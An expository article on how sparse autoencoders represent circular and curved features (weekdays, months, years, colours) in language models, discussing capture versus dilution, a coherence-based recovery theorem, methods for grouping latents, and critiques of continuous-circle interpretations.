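Engels and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, like breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

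They expected an SAE to give a circle its own cluster of latents. Two latents could span the circle's plane, but both would have to be active on nearly every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. An SAE with latents to spare tends instead to place many of them around the circle, with neighbouring latents pointing in similar directions.

For GPT-2 small, they sorted the roughly 25,000 latents of Bloom's layer 7 dictionary into 1,000 clusters by the angles between decoder directions. They inspected about half of the clusters by reconstructing activations from only the latents in each cluster and applying PCA. Weekdays, months and years of the 20th century each formed a circle in the right order. For Mistral 7B, they trained a dictionary with 65,536 latents and found the circles for weekdays and months again, but no other clear case in roughly 2,000 clusters.

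These plots show partial reconstructions, so they depend on the dictionary. The test of whether the model uses the circle doesn't. It used 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", of which Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B 29:

1. Take the activations at the day's token, keep their five leading principal components, and fit a linear map from these to seven equally spaced points on a circle.
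2. Move the activation to another day's point on the circle, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts.
3. Measure how far the model's answer shifts towards the one that is correct for the new day.

In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. No step uses a reconstruction, so the result would be the same even if the dictionary had an FVU of 0.5. The dictionary's error could have mattered only by hiding the circle, and then nobody would have thought to test it.

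Fitting the map on five components could bring seven arbitrary points fairly close to a circle. Engels and colleagues avoided this in a second version of the test by projecting the raw activations onto the plane of the weekday cluster in Mistral's layer 8 dictionary. A linear map can stretch or rotate a plane but can't rearrange points around its centre, so the order of the days must already have been in that plane. After the intervention, the new answer's logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) exceeded the old one's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the directly fitted circle. The dictionary's plane also worked at layer 6, with a difference of 2.32, while the circle fitted at layer 8 had no useful effect there.

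In this version, the dictionary affects the result only through the choice of plane. A badly chosen plane would make the intervention fail, so reconstruction error could cause a false negative but is unlikely to cause a false positive. GPT-2's circles lack this support because the model answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, too few to test it in the same way.

### Nine concepts at layer 19

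Bhalla and colleagues took their reference shapes from raw activations for nine concepts. The prompts included 420 about days, 199 about years and roughly 900 that asked for the colour of a hex code. PCA showed a circle for days, a helix for years, and a bowl-shaped surface for colours, with hue changing around it. Ages and temperatures lay along curved lines.

They then trained dictionaries of five designs (ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on 500 million tokens, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. The main analysis covers only the 16 of the 25 listed dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance. The other nine explained between 84.1% and 84.9%, so the cutoff separates very similar dictionaries. By the share rule, passing it also doesn't guarantee that any particular curve survived.

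### Capture, shattering and dilution

Every curve lies in some flat subspace, whose dimension $k$ can be higher than that of the curve itself. A circle needs one number to locate a point but two dimensions to contain it, while a helix needs three. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent such a shape:

| Regime | Number of latents | Which latents fire |
|---|---|---|
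| Capture | About $k$ | The same group at every point |
| Shattering | Many more than $k$ | A different latent on each stretch, with little overlap |
| Dilution | Many more than $k$ | Several overlapping latents at each point, changing gradually along the curve |

All three can have a low reconstruction error, but they look different to someone inspecting latents one at a time. Under shattering, a latent responds to one stretch of the curve, such as a few neighbouring years. Under dilution, many latents respond to each stretch, and some of them also respond elsewhere.

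To see when each regime occurs, they built artificial activations in 128 dimensions from eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, all scaled to the same size, and formed every activation by adding points on four randomly chosen shapes. They then trained TopK dictionaries with 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 were active at once. For each shape, they picked the decoder directions that explained most of its contribution and measured how well those latents alone reconstructed it. A good score with only $k$ latents indicates capture.

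Capture was best with about four active latents. With fewer, the dictionary shattered the shapes, and with many more it diluted them. The exact optimum is doubtful, because the eight kinds of shape need 2.6 dimensions on average, so four of them together need about ten latents. With only four active, there is one latent per shape, and both of a circle's latents can fire only if another shape has none. In a separate analysis of firing patterns, the groups were clearest with about 8 to 16 active latents, which is more consistent with the estimate of ten.

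Selecting latents in the same way for Llama-3.1-8B revealed dilution. Averaged over concepts and designs, explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents had passed the dimension of the curve. This average could hide a few concepts that some dictionary captures compactly, but it shows that compact capture isn't the usual outcome at this level of explained variance. On the curve of years, most dictionaries had some latents that tracked the last digit, firing once every ten years, and others that tracked the decade, and neither kind on its own would suggest a helix.

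### The subspace recovery theorem

Bhalla and colleagues also prove a condition under which a dictionary must capture a curve. Suppose the curve lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace and the dictionary contains $k$ directions that span exactly that subspace. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the whole dictionary, and suppose that

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1} .$$

If the dictionary reconstructs every point on the curve to within an error $\lambda$, then those $k$ latents alone reconstruct every point to within a constant times $\lambda$. The limit on $\mu$ is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a shape that needs three dimensions.

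This is the coherence condition from sparse coding, applied to a single concept. The constant includes the factor $1/(1-(2k-1)\mu)$, so the guarantee weakens as the overlap approaches the limit. For a circle, the factor is 2.5 when the largest cosine is 0.2 and 10 when it is 0.3.

Trained dictionaries may break the theorem's assumptions in several ways:

- **The group may not exist.** The theorem assumes that some $k$ directions span the subspace, which is already much of what an analyst wants to know. A low error doesn't establish it.
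- **Directions overlap too much.** In Mistral's dictionary, Engels and colleagues found the weekday cluster by linking directions with a cosine of at least 0.5, so that dictionary exceeds the limit for a circle. In some Gemma Scope dictionaries, Michaud and colleagues found between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97. In the one they investigated, all of these neighbours had stopped firing and could be deleted, but pairs with less extreme overlap would remain.
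- **The encoder isn't ideal.** The proof replaces the trained encoder with a search that adds one latent at a time. A trained encoder can choose other latents even if the right group is available.
- **Activations contain other concepts.** The theorem concerns points made up of the curve and nothing else. If an activation needs 64 latents in total, the corresponding limit on $\mu$ is 1/127, or 0.008. No dictionary of 32,768 directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions can meet it, because the Welch bound forces some pair to have a cosine of at least 0.015.

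A further problem is that these SAEs allow only non-negative strengths. Two latents can therefore reach only the wedge between their directions, so covering a circle centred at the origin takes at least three. Any three directions in a plane include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, which exceeds 1/3. The proof avoids this by allowing negative strengths.

The weekday circle may still satisfy the condition if a third dimension is counted for what all weekdays have in common. Three latents at right angles can then represent every point on the circle with non-negative strengths, provided that its radius is at most 0.71 times the common component. The limit on overlap becomes 1/5. The theorem therefore describes a favourable case that an analyst could look for, but an explained variance of 0.85 doesn't imply that this case holds.

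### Which latents belong to one curve

A diluted curve has to be reassembled from its latents, and clustering them by decoder cosine can miss some. Suppose a dictionary covers a circle with equally spaced directions in its plane. With seven directions, neighbours are 51 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.62, so the threshold of 0.5 used for Mistral links them all into one cluster. With five, the cosine is 0.31 and the threshold no longer links them. Under perfect capture, the directions can be at right angles, in which case their cosines don't show that they belong together.

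Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity between latents. For each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature), they used labelled prompts to pick the three most relevant latents, then checked which measures gave high similarity within a concept and low similarity between concepts. Decoder cosine and the correlation between the latents' strengths both failed this test. Two measures based on which latents fire together gave the clearest groups.

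One of these is the conditional probability that a latent fires when another does. The other uses an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. It records each latent as $s_i = 1$ if it fires and $-1$ if it doesn't, and fits

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Bigr).$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the dependence between the firing of latents $i$ and $j$ after accounting for all the other latents. Two latents that fire together only because both tend to fire when a third does should have a coupling near zero, even though they co-occur often.

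Latents that jointly span a curve fire together and have positive couplings, while latents on different stretches of it exclude each other and have negative ones. The search therefore groups latents by the size of the coupling and ignores its sign. Dilution mixes the two signs and makes the groups less distinct, so the method works worst in the regime where real dictionaries seem to be.

Nine latents are too few to show that cosine fails in general, and the method of Engels and colleagues did find weekdays and months in two models. The broader test was a search without labels on a BatchTopK dictionary with 64 active latents. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new group for how much measurement error a scientific text describes. This suggests that searching by firing patterns can find curves nobody had listed, but it does not show how many the search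 misses.

### Reading the curve from a group of latents

An analyst who has found a group of latents can plot their strengths, plot their contribution to each reconstruction, or project the original activations onto the span of their decoder directions. Bhalla and colleagues tried all three methods with the top three latents for days and for colours, and compared the plots with PCA on the activations. Projection preserved the continuous shape best.

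For example, when eight directions cover the circle and only the nearest one is active, each partial reconstruction lies along one of those directions, at a length between 0.92 and 1 times the radius. The circle becomes eight short, separate line segments, even though the explained variance is 95%. Someone studying its shape would wrongly conclude that the concept has eight unconnected parts. But projecting the original activations onto any two neighbouring directions returns the exact circle, because the two directions span the plane.

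Projection removes the encoder's errors because it uses the latents only to choose a subspace, but it still loses any part of the curve outside that subspace. A plot can also make the result look better than it is. Every linear projection turns a circle into an ellipse or a line, so even three random directions could show a faint ring in an enlarged plot. A better test is to compare the share of the concept's variance inside the subspace with the share for random directions.

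Some evidence suggests that the curve is more stable across dictionaries than the latents are. Bhalla and colleagues compared dictionaries of different designs and found that their decoder directions matched weakly. Their latents' responses to random text had little in common, but their responses to inputs from a single concept agreed strongly. Two dictionaries can therefore use different directions to cover a concept and still arrange its values similarly.

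### What lies between the days

A fitted circle passes through points that may not correspond to any input. Engels and colleagues took a first step towards testing these points in Mistral 7B. Adding the words "very early" or "very late" moved a weekday's activation towards the previous or the next day. Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's layer 19 activations in small steps from one day's average to the next, and the answer probabilities changed smoothly.

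Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the weekdays are seven separate states arranged in a circle, not points on a continuous one. They worked mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved the activation around the circle at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. When they did the same at layer 28, near the end of the model, the output changed more smoothly. Smooth behaviour after a late intervention may therefore be weak evidence of how earlier layers represent the concept. The result at layer 19, between the two, is harder to interpret.

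They also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps:

- **Time of day:** Clock times moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large step in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.
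- **Uncertainty:** As a prompt became less certain about which of two days it meant, the activation mostly moved towards the centre of the circle and not around it.
- **Ordinary text:** Activations for the same day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from context that shifted all seven days together. After subtracting that shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the sensitivity result. Part of the step-like pattern comes from the output scores of the weekday names themselves, and nobody knows exactly what causes regions of low sensitivity. They don't dispute the circular arrangement, and they didn't test colours, which, unlike weekdays, vary continuously.

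If they are right, a dictionary with one latent for each day may describe the model well, even though it would count as shattering under Bhalla and colleagues' scheme. This doesn't affect claims about the order of the days or the angles between them. But however accurate the reconstructions are, a claim about the curve between Monday and Tuesday needs inputs that fall between those two days.

In ordinary text, the typical scatter within each day was 0.65 times the circle's radius, so it accounted for about 30% of the variance in the weekday plane. An FVU computed in that plane therefore mixes errors in the context shift with errors in the circle. Gupta and colleagues separated the shift from the circle by putting all seven days into the same sentence and subtracting the average, and an analyst can do the same with the reconstructions.

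### Latents spent on curves

A wider dictionary can reconstruct a curve more accurately without representing any new concept. Covering a circle with eight latents, one active at a time, gives an FVU of 0.050, which falls to 0.013 with 16 latents and 0.003 with 32. In the scaling model of Michaud and colleagues, covering curves more finely can use up most of a large dictionary's latents while rarer features stay undiscovered.

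This happens if $\beta$, which measures how quickly extra latents reduce the error on a curve, is smaller than $\alpha$, which measures how quickly features become rarer. For points on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of only about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. The points on GPT-2's circles also vary in distance from the centre, depending on the strength of the feature.

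Their estimate of $\alpha$ is less convincing. In two Gemma Scope dictionaries, the latents' firing rates fell as rank to the power $-0.57$ and $-0.74$, which they read as an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the power in their formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would be negative, which would favour finding new features. They also give a speculative estimate of 0.07 to 0.34 from the scaling of language models, which is closer to the measured $\beta$. Latents needn't correspond one to one with features, so their firing rates are weak evidence for either a positive or a negative $\alpha$.

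The angles between decoder directions are better evidence. Crowding would produce very close neighbours, and few latents in the Gemma dictionaries have them. In pairs with cosine similarity above 0.97, the latents that still fired often did so on single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE had begun to cover a curve there before the sparsity penalty eliminated the duplicates. A dictionary for the image model Inception-v1 had many more close neighbours, but some may just be duplicates.

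The dilution in Llama-3.1-8B is harder to reconcile with a limit of two latents per dimension. One possible explanation is that many of the latents covering the curve also serve other concepts. The Llama dictionaries don't benefit much from extra width either. Outside the ReLU design, doubling the number of latents changed explained variance by at most 1.3 percentage points, and sometimes lowered it.

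When a wider dictionary scores better, an analyst can compute the FVU within the subspaces of known curves. If most of the improvement is there, the new latents are probably refining old concepts, and counting them as new features would overstate how much more of the model the wider dictionary describes.
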